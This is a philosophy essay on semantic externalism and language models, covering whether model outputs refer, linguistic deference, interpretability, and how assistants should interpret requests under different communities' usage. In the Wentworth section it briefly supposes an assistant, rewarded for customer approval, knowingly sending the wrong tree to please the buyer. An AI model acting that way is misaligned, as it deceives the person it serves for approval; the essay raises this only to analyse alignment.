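Mandelkern and Linzen mention the philosopher Patrick Butlin, who argued in 2021 that externalism supports a conclusion like theirs for chatbots but not for language models. Butlin asked whether a machine could have the concepts it would need to understand us. His main example is a chatbot that asks patients about their symptoms and recommends what to do. To do this well, it has to keep track of facts about skin, such as that there is a red patch on the patient's calf, so representing skin helps it do its job. The only job of GPT-3, a language model from 2020, was to continue text. It could name the king of England before John, but Butlin thought we could explain this by supposing that it represented which sentences are common, without representing any kings.

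The chatbot has no skin and has never had a headache, and Butlin used social externalism to address this lack of experience. If Bert can think about arthritis while half understanding it, then the chatbot's lack of experience may just be another kind of incomplete understanding. This kind is odd, since the chatbot might know everything in the textbooks without ever having felt pain. But Helen Keller, who was deaf and blind from infancy, surely understood the word "red".

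Butlin's distinction between chatbots and models is harder to make now. Language models typically go through further training that rewards true answers, as Chalmers (2025) points out in *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*. If a system's job depends on what its makers shaped it to do, as Butlin held, such a model's job is no longer only to continue text. Butlin's argument that GPT-3 lacked our concepts therefore doesn't easily apply to the models people use today.

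### Does borrowing a word take an intention?

Kripke gave the example of someone who hears "Napoleon" and decides it would be a nice name for a pet aardvark. The name has a history that leads back to the emperor, but the aardvark's owner isn't using it to talk about him. Kripke concluded that for a name to keep its reference, people who pick it up must intend to use it for the same thing as the person they heard it from.

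Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025) argue in *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless* that words have a literal meaning on a particular occasion only if the speaker has certain intentions, and that language models have none of the right kind. When Sita says "There is something in the boot", she may mean footwear, as a Canadian would, or the back of a car, as a British speaker might, and her intention determines which. For her to mean the back of a car, it is enough that she has a concept of car boots and that a thought containing it leads her to speak. She needn't think about conventions or be able to describe them.

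They give several reasons why models lack even this. A model first breaks text into pieces, which needn't be whole words, and gives each piece a number. "Bat" gets the same number whether it means the animal or the thing used to hit a ball. The same type of network can also learn from images, proteins or brain scans, so nothing in the numbers shows that they stand for words. They also say that if a model intends anything, it intends to predict the next piece of text, because that is what training rewards.

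The first reason is weaker than it looks, because the number for "bat" is only where the processing starts. Mandelkern and Linzen cite a 2019 study of BERT, an earlier language model, which found that once the model had taken the surrounding text into account, its representations of an ambiguous word fell into separate clusters for the separate senses. The second reason might prove too much, since nerve cells also fire in much the same way whether a signal began in an eye or an ear.

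The point about training is more serious, but a system can learn more than the thing it is trained to predict. Chalmers describes a network that learned to play the board game Othello. Researchers could read the positions of the pieces from its internal activity, and when they changed the activity for a black piece to the activity for a white one, the network made moves that suited the altered board. So the network was keeping track of a board, which is some evidence that such systems represent what their inputs are about, but not that they intend to use words the way people use them.

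This leaves at least three ideas of what deference by a machine would be. The least demanding is simply to have acquired a word from people who use it. Hattiangadi and Schoubye call this "weak deference" and think it is too weak, because the aardvark's owner has it too. Mandelkern and Linzen allow that something more may be necessary, perhaps an implicit intention to conform to a speech community of the sort that we readily attribute to small children. They leave open whether models have it. Butlin asked for a disposition to change one's use of a word to match the experts'. His example is a chatbot that calls a mark left by a marker pen a tattoo, and stops doing so when the patient corrects it. For Hattiangadi and Schoubye, that wouldn't be enough without a concept behind the word. (Cappelen and Deutsch would drop the requirement altogether.)

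Butlin's standard has the advantage of being testable, but it needs a refinement. Suppose Bert tells a chatbot that arthritis can occur in the thigh, and the chatbot apologizes and agrees. It has accepted a correction from someone who misunderstands the word. A system that accepts everyone's corrections isn't deferring to doctors, so to count as deferring about "arthritis", it should also be disposed to reject Bert's correction.

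### Why "water" doesn't mean oxygen

Ostertag makes a different criticism of Mandelkern and Linzen in *Language Models and Externalism*. The history of our word "water" seems to explain why it applies to H2O and not to XYZ, the liquid on Twin Earth, since that history includes H2O and no XYZ. But it can't explain why the word applies to H2O and not to oxygen, because oxygen was also present wherever people used the word around water.

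Deferring to chemists doesn't obviously help, because chemists use the word "water" differently on different occasions. A chemist who asks for warm water to heat a reaction will accept the usual mixture of isotopes, but one doing a very sensitive experiment may need something more exact. Other speakers would have to defer to the right uses, and the word's history alone doesn't explain how they do that. Ostertag accepts that language models' words could refer if the models have the right intentions or if reference doesn't require deference, but he doubts that either condition holds.

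He seems right that a chain of causes isn't enough, but it doesn't follow that every new user of the word has to solve the problem again. People wanted a word for a liquid to drink and wash in, and this ruled out oxygen long before anyone had heard of it. A child who learns "water" today inherits that restriction without having to choose between a compound and its ingredients. A model might inherit it too, if it can inherit a word's application at all. So the objection returns to Kripke's question of whether inheriting a word requires an intention.

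### Externalism without human assumptions

Mandelkern and Linzen think that ordinary externalism may already cover language models. Cappelen and Dever (2024), in *Making AI Intelligible*, also use the externalist tradition to explain how people and AI systems could understand each other, but they think philosophers shaped that tradition too closely around human beings. Kripke's account, for example, relies on acts of naming and on speakers' intentions. Cappelen and Dever want a more abstract account in which training can determine reference instead. According to Hattiangadi and Schoubye, Cappelen and Dever propose that a system can refer to the dominant source of a set of information it received in training. If most of what a model has absorbed in connection with "elm" comes ultimately from elms, its word "elm" is about elms, regardless of what, if anything, the model intends.

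Hattiangadi and Schoubye object that millions of men are called Muhammad, so if a famous boxer is the main source of what a model has absorbed under that name, a credit report it writes for another Muhammad will be about the boxer. This is a problem if the model has one body of information for each name, but less of one if it keeps different Muhammads apart, as BERT did with the senses of ambiguous words. The word "elm" raises less of a problem, since most people who write about elms are writing about the same trees.

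Cappelen and Dever (2024) warn in *AI with Alien Content and Alien Metasemantics* that an AI system could use our words for contents unlike ours. If a program prints "Lucie is high risk", that alone doesn't show that its output means Lucie is high risk. They imagine a town where people are dying younger and nobody knows why. A system searches medical records, weather data, crime reports and traffic records, and finds a factor that links certain hospital patients, a flock of migrating birds and a recent spell of high air pressure. The factor might be a disease we hadn't noticed, or it might cut across all our categories, so that we couldn't translate the system's label for it.

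The facts that give a system's outputs their content could also be unfamiliar. Perhaps what GPT-3 meant by "snow is white" depended partly on how Common Crawl, the web archive that supplied much of its training text, extracts and stores pages. Cappelen and Dever don't accept every proposal of this kind. If someone claims that the arrangement of a pet rock's quartz crystals means the rock is saying that it's snowing, we can reasonably ask what crystals have to do with saying anything.

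They also point out that externalism about our own language rests on facts that could have been otherwise. Our words depend on experts partly because we are disposed to accept experts' corrections, and people who never accepted them might speak a language to which Burge's arguments didn't apply. (This is hard to reconcile with Cappelen and Deutsch's paper, which denies that deference is needed.) If that is right, we can't assume that a machine's words work like ours just because they look the same.

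We could try to adopt an AI system's unfamiliar category by deferring to the system. Suppose we introduce the word "gloobish" for whatever makes a certain machine's red light flash. The word could *mean* "whatever makes the light flash", which tells us almost nothing new. Or it could stand for the property itself, with the machine's behavior determining which property that is. Searle's suggestion about "elm" is like the first option, and Putnam's view is closer to the second. Cappelen and Dever doubt that we can easily take the second option, because deferring to someone may involve thinking they know more about the subject, and an AI system may not know things in our sense.

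Alien content seems unlikely for a request like Martin's, because the danger is greater when a system makes up its own categories than when it learns ours from millions of people who were using them. A model's category could still differ from ours in borderline cases, for instance if the nursery catalogs it learned from often listed hornbeams as elms. But we could discover this the same way we discover it about each other, by asking about particular trees.

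### Reading a model's thoughts from the inside

Another way to find out what a model takes "elm" to apply to would be to look inside it. Chalmers proposes, as a long-term goal, "thought logging", a method that would list an AI system's beliefs, goals and other attitudes as they change. An entry for a chess program might record that it has the goal of winning and gives a certain move an 80% chance of achieving that. He doesn't require the system to have a mind, since even a thermostat has goals in the relevant sense.

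If content depends on the surroundings, as externalists hold, we can't learn what a model's attitudes are about from a complete description of its internal state alone. Hattiangadi and Schoubye imagine a language with the same grammar as English but wildly different meanings. If everything else stayed the same, including the statistics of the text, a model trained on it would end up with the same internal settings as one trained on English. They use this case to argue against the idea that models inherit meaning by being sensitive to what people can understand. An externalist can treat the two models as another pair of duplicates that are internally alike but differ in content.

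Chalmers suggests three ways to handle this. We could give the interpreter facts about the system's surroundings as well as its internals, though we may not know which facts matter. We could log only narrow content, which doesn't depend on the surroundings. Or we could use the surroundings where we know them and descriptions where we don't, writing "the clear liquid around here" instead of "water". He thinks we would usually lose little explanatory power this way. That is plausible for predicting what a system will do, but if a goal is logged as treating "the painful condition that this patient calls arthritis", the description doesn't settle whether the goal includes treating the thigh.

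Social externalism may cause less trouble here than Putnam's physical externalism. Bert and Ernie could be identical because neither had come across any information about whether arthritis can occur in the thigh. The training data of a model that learns from a whole community's writing will contain plenty. Doctors in Bert's country write that arthritis affects the joints, while doctors in Ernie's write about treating it in the thigh, so models trained in the two countries would almost certainly differ internally. Models trained on texts from Earth and Twin Earth in 1750 might not differ at all, because nobody had yet written anything that distinguished the liquids. So when content depends on usage, much of what it depends on may have affected the model's internals.

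Someone still has to interpret the trace. Researchers at the AI company Anthropic found a pattern of activity in one of its models that responded to text and pictures of the Golden Gate Bridge. When they amplified the pattern, the model kept bringing up the bridge. But Chalmers notes that other bridges could also activate it, and the researchers had another copy of the model judge what the examples had in common. To decide which examples were about arthritis, someone looking for an "arthritis" pattern this way would need to know how doctors use the word.

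### Meaning something and tracking usage

A model could mean something by "elm" without being able to identify what people apply the word to, and the reverse is also possible. Putnam meant elms by "elm" but couldn't have found one in a park. If Mandelkern and Linzen are right, a model's word might refer to elms while being produced by a model just as bad at recognizing them. Even if Hattiangadi and Schoubye are right that a model's outputs are meaningless, Ines could still ask a chatbot how to recognize an elm, read that the two sides of the leaf usually meet the stalk unevenly, and go and find one.

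Hattiangadi and Schoubye say that we give a language model's outputs an "ersatz" meaning by treating them as if a competent speaker had written them, and that we often learn true things this way. If a chatbot answers a question about flying mammals with a sentence containing the word "bats", we take the word to refer to the animals. They consider this a useful pretense. It is useful only because the output fits the way people use the words, and we can check that fit without deciding whether the model means anything.

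The word "elm" represents Martin's request well enough to pass it on, since the nursery can do the rest. Martin did no more than that himself when he asked Ines. But to choose between two trees, or to notice that a supplier has sent the wrong one, something in the system has to distinguish elms from beeches roughly as botanists do.

Whether it does so depends on whose usage it learned. Mandelkern and Linzen accept that models may belong to many speech communities at once, because their training text comes from many places. These communities don't contribute equally. *How Does "English (US)" Become the Default?* (2026) compares American and British spelling, vocabulary, grammar and usage at several stages of building a language model. Its measure of which variety a text leans toward was 93.18% accurate when tested on news articles from the BBC and HuffPost. The researchers found a tilt toward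 American English in encyclopedic, web and mixed training text, and in models' answers.

A model that favours American English in its writing may still understand British people, just as an American who always writes "trunk" may know what a boot is. But the preference does suggest which meaning the model is likely to choose when the context doesn't settle it, as when someone in London asks for a recipe with chicory. *Far Out* (2026) comes closer to testing understanding, using Australian and Indian slang. Models have to supply a slang word, with or without guidance, or pick it from a list, which is probably easier.

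Neither study directly tests whether a model applies a word to the same things as a particular group of people, which is what an externalist would want to know. Such a test would describe borderline cases and vary only the community. A researcher could ask the model whether a pale, pointed head is chicory if the customer is in London, and then if she is in Chicago. Another question could be whether a poultry dealer would call an old stewing bird a chicken. The model should hedge its answer to that question because the witnesses in the New York case disagreed, and confidently giving either side's definition would misrepresent the trade's usage.

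### When models change the usage

*Technohybridism* describes how language models in turn influence the community's language, a process it calls recursive semantic normalization. People reuse wording that a model has produced and build it into templates or textbooks, and it becomes part of the language that others learn from. This can happen even if no new model learns from the results, although later models probably will.

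People already have a good deal of machine-assisted text to learn from. *Technohybridism* cites estimates that authors used language models on at least 13.5% of the biomedical abstracts published in 2024, and that by late that year models had helped to write about 14% of the text of United Nations press releases. It also cites a study that found words typical of chatbots had become more common in unscripted speech. People can also resist this influence. "Delve" became much rarer in scientific abstracts after people learned that ChatGPT used it unusually often.

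None of this shows that any word has come to apply to different things. People can say "delve" more often without changing what it means. *Technohybridism* ranks the possible effects, from shifts in how often words are used, through stock phrases and ways of framing a subject, to changes in definitions and distinctions. There is substantial evidence for shifts in word frequency, less for changes in phrases and framing, and none yet for changed definitions. Changed definitions should matter most to a social externalist, because they could change what people's beliefs and intentions are about.

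Suppose a model often uses "arthritis" for any lasting pain in a limb, and clinics use it to draft their leaflets. If doctors correct the leaflets, the word keeps its meaning and Bert is still wrong to think he has arthritis in his thigh. If they let the wording stand, patients will learn it, and some of those patients will become doctors. *Technohybridism* gives three signs that a common way of talking has become a norm: people correct departures from it, they expect it of each other, and they write it into official documents. Once doctors corrected anyone who used "arthritis" only for the joints, someone like Bert would be right.

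Words have always changed through mistakes that caught on, as "bead" did, but those mistakes usually began in one place and spread from speaker to speaker. Millions of people now get wording from the same few models, so one small bias can shift all their usage in the same direction at once. *Technohybridism* cites an experiment in which AI suggestions moved Indian participants' writing toward Western styles. If British cooks used a model biased toward American usage to write their menus, "endive" could gradually come to mean the pale heads in London too. A later model trained on those menus would then use the word correctly by London standards, partly because an earlier model's mistake had helped change them.

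## An AI assistant that serves one person

Suppose Nora asks an AI assistant, rather than her brother, to order shallots. The assistant thinks, as she does, that pearl onions are shallots, and it orders those. Christiano's *Clarifying “AI Alignment”* defines an AI system as aligned with a person, H, if it is trying to do what H wants it to do. By this definition, the assistant may still be perfectly aligned with Nora. The definition concerns the assistant's motives, not its knowledge or ability, so learning more would make it a better assistant without making it more aligned. An aligned assistant can misunderstand an instruction, overlook a side effect or be wrong about what H prefers.

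### Apples and oranges

In Christiano's example, an assistant goes to the store to buy apples for H because it thinks H likes them, but H prefers oranges. Whether the assistant is "trying to do what H wants" depends on how we read the phrase. On the *de dicto* reading, it is, because it aims at whatever H wants and buys apples only because it believes H wants them. On the *de re* reading, it isn't, because the phrase picks out the particular thing H in fact wants, which is oranges, and the assistant isn't aiming at that.

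Christiano intends the *de dicto* reading. He thinks the *de re* reading would also be defensible, but that it would add many problems that are less urgent and probably need very different techniques. The *de dicto* reading also has a practical advantage. Suppose H wants oranges. An assistant trained to buy oranges for everyone is aiming at what H in fact wants, but it would keep buying them if H stopped wanting them. An assistant that aims at whatever H wants would stop as soon as it found out.

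This choice affects what the community argument can show. If alignment only requires aiming at whatever Nora wants, then a mistake about how greengrocers use "shallot" is a gap in the assistant's knowledge, like a mistake about the shop's opening hours. The argument might then show that an assistant needs a model of Nora's linguistic community to serve her well, but not to be aligned with her. On the *de re* reading, an assistant that aims at the wrong vegetable isn't aligned, so usage would matter to alignment itself.

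But usage can also matter on Christiano's reading, because it isn't clear what the phrase "what H wants" refers to. He calls it even more problematic than "trying" and says that clarifying it is part of the alignment problem. Suppose two assistants both know that pearl onions aren't shallots and that Nora thinks they are. One takes "what Nora wants" to mean whatever fits her own idea of a shallot, and orders pearl onions. The other takes it to mean what she asked for, as greengrocers would understand her words, and keeps looking for shallots. Neither assistant is missing any facts about onions, greengrocers or Nora, but they are trying to do different things, and a social externalist and an internalist might disagree about which of them is trying to do what Nora wants.

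### What counts as getting the request right

The community argument begins with the claim that usage partly fixes what a person intends. The cases support this best for words that a person only half understands or whose meaning they leave to others, so the claim applies to Martin's order for an elm but not to Bert's wish to get rid of the pain in his leg. The argument then claims that modeling an intention requires representing its content correctly. This is true of a system that fills Martin's order, because it has to identify what would fulfil the order, but not of a system that only has to predict what he will say.

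A user's intention may often have no definite content for an assistant to get right. Großmann (2026), in *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient*, points out that "intention" can refer to an explicit instruction, a broader goal, an expected consequence, or an outcome that the user would have endorsed. Since nobody can observe intentions directly, people can easily reconstruct them afterwards and describe almost any bad result as unintended. Großmann thinks we should instead judge a system against a target fixed in advance.

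If Burge is right, Nora's complaint that she didn't get what she asked for isn't a reconstruction of this kind, even though she makes it only after a greengrocer has corrected her. Usage had already settled what counted as a shallot when she placed the order, so someone could have known then that pearl onions wouldn't fulfil it. Social externalism therefore gives the assistant a target that doesn't depend on hindsight, but only for the explicit instruction. Her broader goal was a good stew, and pearl onions might serve that well enough. An assistant that distinguished the instruction from the goal could tell her that the shop had no shallots and ask whether pearl onions would do.

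### Reusing the principal's word

The weakest step in the first half of the argument is the third, which claims that a system can represent a content correctly only if it also represents whatever fixes that content. Ines got Martin's order right by thinking about elms, without thinking about the botanists whose usage fixes what "elm" means.

Burge similarly argued in his 1988 paper on self-knowledge that people can know about physical objects by seeing them, without first knowing the conditions that make such knowledge possible. Someone who sees a barn doesn't need a theory of light to know it is there. Likewise, an assistant that shares Martin's language can write "one elm" on the order form, or send a photograph of a tree to a botanist and ask what it is. Botanists' usage then helps determine what the assistant has ordered, even if the assistant contains no description of botanists.

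Chalmers thinks that if externalism is true, interpreting an AI system requires knowledge of its environment. Someone might cite this to defend the third step. By the same reasoning, interpreting Martin's order requires knowledge of his environment, but knowledge of trees can be enough.

Reusing the word works less well when people use it differently. If an American in London asks for chicory, an assistant that repeats "chicory" to a London greengrocer may order the wrong vegetable. Borderline cases also cause trouble. If the nursery has only a cross between an elm and a related tree, writing "elm" on the form won't settle whether the cross will do.

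The assistant's task is harder still when usage gives no guidance. Suppose Clara tells her assistant to order only vegetarian food, and a shop begins to sell chicken grown from cells without killing a bird. If people haven't yet settled whether to call this vegetarian, the assistant can't decide from the word alone whether to order it. A complete model of her community's usage wouldn't help either, because there is no settled usage to model. The assistant would do better to find out why Clara avoids meat. The example shows that reusing a word isn't always enough, but it doesn't support the claim that the assistant needs a model of the community.

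So the third step needs to be weaker. *Deference and Self-Knowledge* suggests how, although it is about knowing one's own thoughts. To know that I am thinking about water, I need to rule out only relevant alternatives, and thoughts about the liquid on Twin Earth aren't relevant, because nobody here has any contact with that planet. Likewise, an assistant in London has to consider that a customer may be using "chicory" as Americans do, since Americans shop there. It can ignore imaginary planets, and also most real disagreements about words, as long as those disagreements make no difference to what it might buy. It needs to tell apart only the usages that its principal might actually be relying on and that call for different actions.

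### When a question is worth asking

An example with invented numbers shows how little knowledge of usage this can take. Dana grew up in Chicago and has lived in London for some years. She asks her assistant to order chicory for dinner, and the shop has both pale heads and curly leaves. The assistant can estimate the chance that a given salad fulfils her request with the formula

P(object fulfils request) = Σ P(principal defers to *c*) × covers(*c*, object)

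The sum runs over the communities *c* whose usage Dana might accept as correct. The term "covers" is 1 if community *c* applies the word to the object and 0 if it doesn't. For a borderline object it could be a fraction.

| Community | Chance that Dana defers to it | Covers pale heads? | Covers curly leaves? |
|---|---|---|---|
| British shoppers | 0.6 | 1 | 0 |
| American shoppers | 0.3 | 0 | 1 |
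| Growers who use the word for both | 0.1 | 1 | 1 |

The chance that pale heads fulfil the request is 0.6 + 0 + 0.1 = 0.7. For curly leaves it is 0 + 0.3 + 0.1 = 0.4. The two add up to more than 1 because either salad would fulfil the request if Dana is talking like a grower.

The assistant should order pale heads if it has to guess, but it could also ask "The pale heads or the curly leaves?" Suppose that the wrong salad would cost Dana £5 in trouble, and that an interruption costs her 50p. Guessing has an expected cost of 0.3 × £5 = £1.50. If there is still a 5% chance of a mistake after she answers, asking costs 50p plus 0.05 × £5, or 75p in total. So the question is worth asking. In general, it is worth asking when

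(chance of error without asking − chance of error after asking) × cost of error > cost of asking

Here the left side is (0.30 − 0.05) × £5 = £1.25, which is more than 50p. If the wrong salad cost Dana less than £2, the assistant should guess. It should also guess if she had never left London and the chance of error were only 3%, since even a perfect answer would then save her just 15p. The question "Do you mean chicory?" is never worth asking, because it would leave the chance of error at 30%.

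Christiano lists similar considerations. He says an aligned assistant should decide whether to ask about apples and oranges by estimating how important the decision is to H, how confident it is in its guess, and how annoying the question would be. It can also get this wrong, for example by not realizing that H wouldn't mind an interruption, and still be aligned.

The assistant learns from Dana's answer which salad to buy, but not which community she defers to. So one question can replace a good deal of knowledge about her linguistic habits, though the assistant needed to know something about British and American usage to think of asking it. A similar question wouldn't work for Martin, who would have no idea whether he wanted the tree with the uneven leaf base. The assistant has to rely on people who know trees, or ask him whose opinion he wants to go by.

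### The same words and different pictures

Knowing a community's usage may also leave much of a request open. In *Alignment Games*, Subramonyam, Agrawala and Follmer (2026) imagine a person who asks an AI system to make a poster "more visually appealing for a five-year-old". The system produces bright colors and cartoons, but the person had in mind bold shapes and less text, which a child could understand from across the room. Both results fit the words, and nobody could learn from a dictionary or an expert which one the person asked for.

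Subramonyam and colleagues describe each side's interpretation as a "situated conceptual frame", a temporary picture of what matters for the task. It includes attributes such as color and amount of text, preferred values for them, how they constrain each other, and how much each one matters. Two people can agree that a poster should be both playful and readable and still clash because they rank these differently. Subramonyam and colleagues propose letting the user correct the frame as well as the poster. If the system showed that it was considering color, lettering and imagery, the user could point out that the amount of text was missing. If the user only said that the poster was "too childish", the system might change the colors when the problem was the cartoons. The framework comes from a review of earlier research and existing systems, not from an experiment showing that people get better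 posters this way.

None of this depends on externalism. The person who wanted a simpler poster wouldn't defer to anyone about what "appealing" covers. So even a perfect model of the linguistic community would sometimes not be enough to serve one of its members, because part of what that person wants depends on how they themselves picture the task.

That picture also matters when a system learns by watching someone instead of listening. *Concept Alignment as a Prerequisite for Value Alignment* (Rane, Sucholutsky and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of Alice, who wants coffee and much prefers a family bakery to a fast-food place. The bakery is in a closed courtyard that she can reach only by cutting through a building. She doesn't realize the building is unlocked, so she goes to the fast-food place. An observer who assumes she knows it is unlocked will conclude that she prefers fast food.

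Inverse reinforcement learning, a method for working out what someone values from what they do, commonly makes this assumption. If ζ is the path Alice takes and *R* is the reward she assigns to each destination, the standard method estimates

P(*R* | ζ) ∝ P(ζ | *R*) P(*R*)

That is, a reward is more probable if it was plausible beforehand and would have made her path likely. Rane and colleagues add a second unknown, *T̃*, for how Alice thinks the streets work:

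P(*R*, *T̃* | ζ) ∝ P(ζ | *R*, *T̃*) P(*R*, *T̃*)

Now the observer can explain her path by supposing that she likes the bakery but doesn't know how to get there.

They also derive a limit on how much worse the observer might do by ignoring *T̃*. The limit is proportional to the largest possible reward, to the mismatch between Alice's picture and the real streets, and to γ/(1 − γ)², where γ is between 0 and 1 and is higher when later rewards count more. This factor is 90 when γ is 0.9 and 9,900 when γ is 0.99. So a small mistake about what Alice knows could matter a great deal in a task with distant consequences, though the limit covers the worst case and the usual loss may be smaller.

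In simulated mazes, the method that considered only rewards did as well as the joint method when the simulated walker knew about the shortcuts. When the walker didn't know about them and could reach the preferred goal in only one maze out of three, the rewards-only method picked the wrong goal with high confidence, while the joint method picked the right one. In a follow-up, 100 people saw the same routes and judged whether each walker knew about the shortcuts and which goal the walker preferred. Their answers matched the joint method's much more closely than the rewards-only method's.

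This is good evidence that an observer should consider what a person believes, but "concept alignment" may be a slightly grand name for it, because Alice surely has the concept of an unlocked door and is wrong only about this one. The argument also doesn't rely on externalism, since *T̃* is Alice's own picture of the streets, and an internalist could accept every step. If anything, it supports the opposite conclusion from the community argument, because a system that wants to explain why Bert points at his thigh when he talks about arthritis needs to know his mistaken idea of the disease rather than his doctor's correct one.

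Rane, Bruna and colleagues (2024) argue more broadly in *Concept Alignment* that AI systems and people must understand the world through the same concepts before anyone can align their values. They warn that using the same words isn't enough. One image classifier learned to apply the label "wolf" to pictures with snow in the background, so a naturalist who asked it for photographs of wolves might get a husky in a snowy garden. They also cite the philosopher W. V. O. Quine's thought experiment in which a linguist hears a speaker of an unknown language say "gavagai" and point toward a rabbit. What the linguist has seen fits several meanings, including a rabbit, a part of a rabbit, or a brief stage in a rabbit's life. They conclude that mutual understanding should rest on a shared conceptual structure, not on using language in the same way.

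An externalist would disagree about what it takes to share a concept. Another of their examples is a young child who thinks that a tall, thin glass holds more juice than a short, wide one, although both hold the same amount. They say that an adult has a concept of volume that the child lacks. But if the child and the adult are arguing about which glass holds more juice, they must be talking about the same thing, just as Bert and his doctor were both talking about arthritis. The child would still be bad at dividing the juice fairly. Similarly, a system can have thoughts with the right content, if it has thoughts at all, and still apply its concepts too poorly to be useful.

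Their standard for success also depends on the community, but for reasons that don't rely on Putnam or Burge. They suggest finding out what people typically understand by a word such as "apple", and expecting an AI system to understand what a reasonable person would. Perhaps most people first think of a red apple, but many think of a green one. An assistant that met this standard would know a lot about how people in general think of apples, and it could adjust to a particular person by talking to them.

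### What a person's values point to

When Martin asks for an elm, he wants a real elm, not just something he will take for one. The AI alignment researcher John Wentworth argued in *The Pointers Problem* (2020) that people's values are generally like this, and that this makes them hard to specify. People care about things like trees, cars and other people's happiness, which they don't observe directly but infer from what they see and hear. In a person's model of the world, such things are what statisticians call latent variables, quantities that the model uses to explain the data but that are not in the data. Yet people want the real things to go well, not just their estimates of them. For example, someone can hope that a friend who went missing ten years ago has had a happy life, even if they never find out.

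An AI system that ignored the difference could wrongly conclude that people prefer massacres that stay out of the news. Wentworth imagines a system that shows people pictures of possible worlds and asks them to rank the worlds. People rank a world low when its pictures include news reports of mass graves, but in other worlds they don't notice the killing.

To avoid this, the system has to work out what in the real world, if anything, a person's variables correspond to. Wentworth calls this the pointers problem. Sometimes there is nothing. A person may value the happiness of ghosts, and want the ghosts actually to be happy, but no action could bring that about if there are no ghosts. (Bert's intention to have the arthritis in his thigh treated is in the same position, since no such arthritis exists.)

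The essay compares one person's model with the world and doesn't mention how other people use words. That comparison may be enough for many concepts, because things like trees form patterns that even an alien could recognize. But Martin's model contains one variable for elms and another for beeches, and the two differ only in name. Comparing his model with the trees in a park couldn't show which variable goes with which tree. The variables' names do show this, because other people use those names to distinguish the trees. Social externalism therefore partly solves the pointers problem in cases where a person's own model contains too little to determine what its variables refer to.

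It is only partial because a system could understand Martin's words without acting on them. An assistant rewarded in training for customers' approval might know what an elm is and still send Martin a beech because it expects him to be delighted.

In *Natural Latents* (2025), Wentworth and David Lorell look for conditions that guarantee that one agent's concept translates into another's. They suppose that two agents, Alice and Bob, make the same predictions about some observations but explain them with different latent variables. For example, the observations might be 1,000 rolls of a die that may be biased, split into two batches of 500. Alice explains the rolls by the die's bias. Either batch alone is enough to estimate the bias fairly precisely, which Wentworth and Lorell call redundancy. Once we know the bias, seeing one batch doesn't help us predict the other, which they call mediation.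 They prove that if Alice's variable has both properties, then any variable Bob uses to explain the connection between the batches must contain enough information to recover hers. Without further assumptions, only variables with both properties have this guarantee. The result also holds approximately when the conditions hold approximately.

This might explain why two botanists with different theories can both have the concept of an elm. It doesn't directly help with Martin, who couldn't predict what an elm's leaves look like and so doesn't make the same predictions about trees as a botanist. We could include what people say among the observations, since he does expect botanists to call certain trees elms. But then the system would be modeling usage as well as trees, as it must if the community argument is right. It is also unclear how many ordinary concepts meet the conditions. *A Test Suite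 for Concepts* (2026) criticizes this line of research for having too few examples of different kinds of concepts and for tying the mathematics to them too loosely. "Arthritis" would be a good example to add, because an explicit definition groups several diseases under it.

*The Plan − 2025 Update* (2025) describes Wentworth's wider plan, which is to learn to read an AI system's internal concepts, find one that would make a good target, and direct the system toward it. If content depends partly on usage, the person choosing the target would have to check how the system applies a concept as well as how it represents the concept internally. For example, a concept labeled "what the user asked for" might match either Nora's idea of a shallot or the greengrocer's.

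### Talking instead of watching

Anyone who wonders why Alice went to the fast-food place could ask her. LaCroix gives a similar reason, among others, for claiming that linguistic communication is necessary for robust value alignment. Many different sets of values can explain the same behavior, so learning someone's values by observation is slow and ambiguous, and in high-stakes situations there may be no time to watch them make enough choices.

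LaCroix's main argument comes from economics. When a principal delegates a task to an agent, things can go wrong even if both want the same outcome. Suppose the principal picks a number, and both win a prize if the agent guesses it. The agent will probably guess wrong because it doesn't know which number was picked. Conversely, in an idealized economic model, a principal who knows everything the agent knows can write a contract that gets even a selfish agent to do what the principal wants. He concludes that value alignment is mainly a problem of unequal information. Harder tasks require richer communication, and only language, because its words can be combined, lets people describe their goals as precisely as they need to.

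The number game doesn't require language, since the principal could hold up fingers. LaCroix accepts that simple signals are enough for simple tasks. Language is the best tool we know for complicated tasks, but it doesn't follow that nothing else could work. It is much easier to accept the weaker claim that language is highly valuable for aligning values, which LaCroix says the arguments at least make plausible.

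LaCroix doesn't rely on Putnam or Burge, but his argument could support the community argument's conclusion without starting from the content of a single request. If an assistant has to learn a person's values through language, it has to understand that person's words, and the meanings of some of those words will depend on other people's usage. This argument doesn't require settling whether a language model's words refer to anything, because LaCroix thinks a merely functional grasp of language might be enough for certain problems of unequal information. He doubted that the language models of the time had even that.

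In *Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem*, LaCroix (2026) gives information a smaller role. He now says misalignment arises along three axes: the system's objectives, the information available to each side, and the question of whose interests count. He still thinks conflicting incentives are neither necessary nor sufficient for trouble between people. But he says a badly specified objective can cause trouble by itself when the agent is an AI system, because nobody can specify an objective completely. This weakens the earlier argument, since better communication might not change such an objective.

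### From usage to values

Even if an assistant needs to know how a community uses some words, that knowledge need not give it a model of the community's shared values, contrary to the optional last step of the community argument. That step is clearly false for "elm". Ines could learn from a botany book exactly which trees the word covers, but she would learn nothing about people's values except that somebody thought the difference worth naming.

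It is more plausible for words like "selfish", which philosophers call thick because they seem to combine description with evaluation. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Thick Ethical Concepts* contrasts "selfish" with "bad". Calling an act bad says almost nothing else about it, but a selfish act must also involve putting oneself ahead of others to some degree. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Thick Concepts* includes how thick concepts combine the two among its open questions.

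John McDowell argued in 1981 that we may be unable to separate the description from the evaluation in a thick concept such as rudeness. Suppose an outsider tries to learn a community's word for rudeness as a purely descriptive label, without understanding why its members object to rude behavior. The outsider could memorize a list of rude acts, but wouldn't know whether a new act was rude. Interrupting someone may be rude at a funeral and friendly at a party, and the only thing that connects the rude cases may be that they are rude. Roberts (2011), in *Shapelessness and the Thick*, calls this the view that evaluative concepts are "shapeless" in nonevaluative terms. She argues that anyone who thinks thick concepts are irreducibly thick has to accept this view, along with a radical form of holism on which the moral significance of any feature can depend on everything else in the situation.

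If this is right, an assistant that could reliably tell whether a new email was rude would have to represent what people mind about rudeness, but it wouldn't have to mind rudeness. An anthropologist, for example, can understand what a community finds insulting without being insulted. The last step of the argument requires only a *model* of people's values, so the argument has some force for words like "rude".

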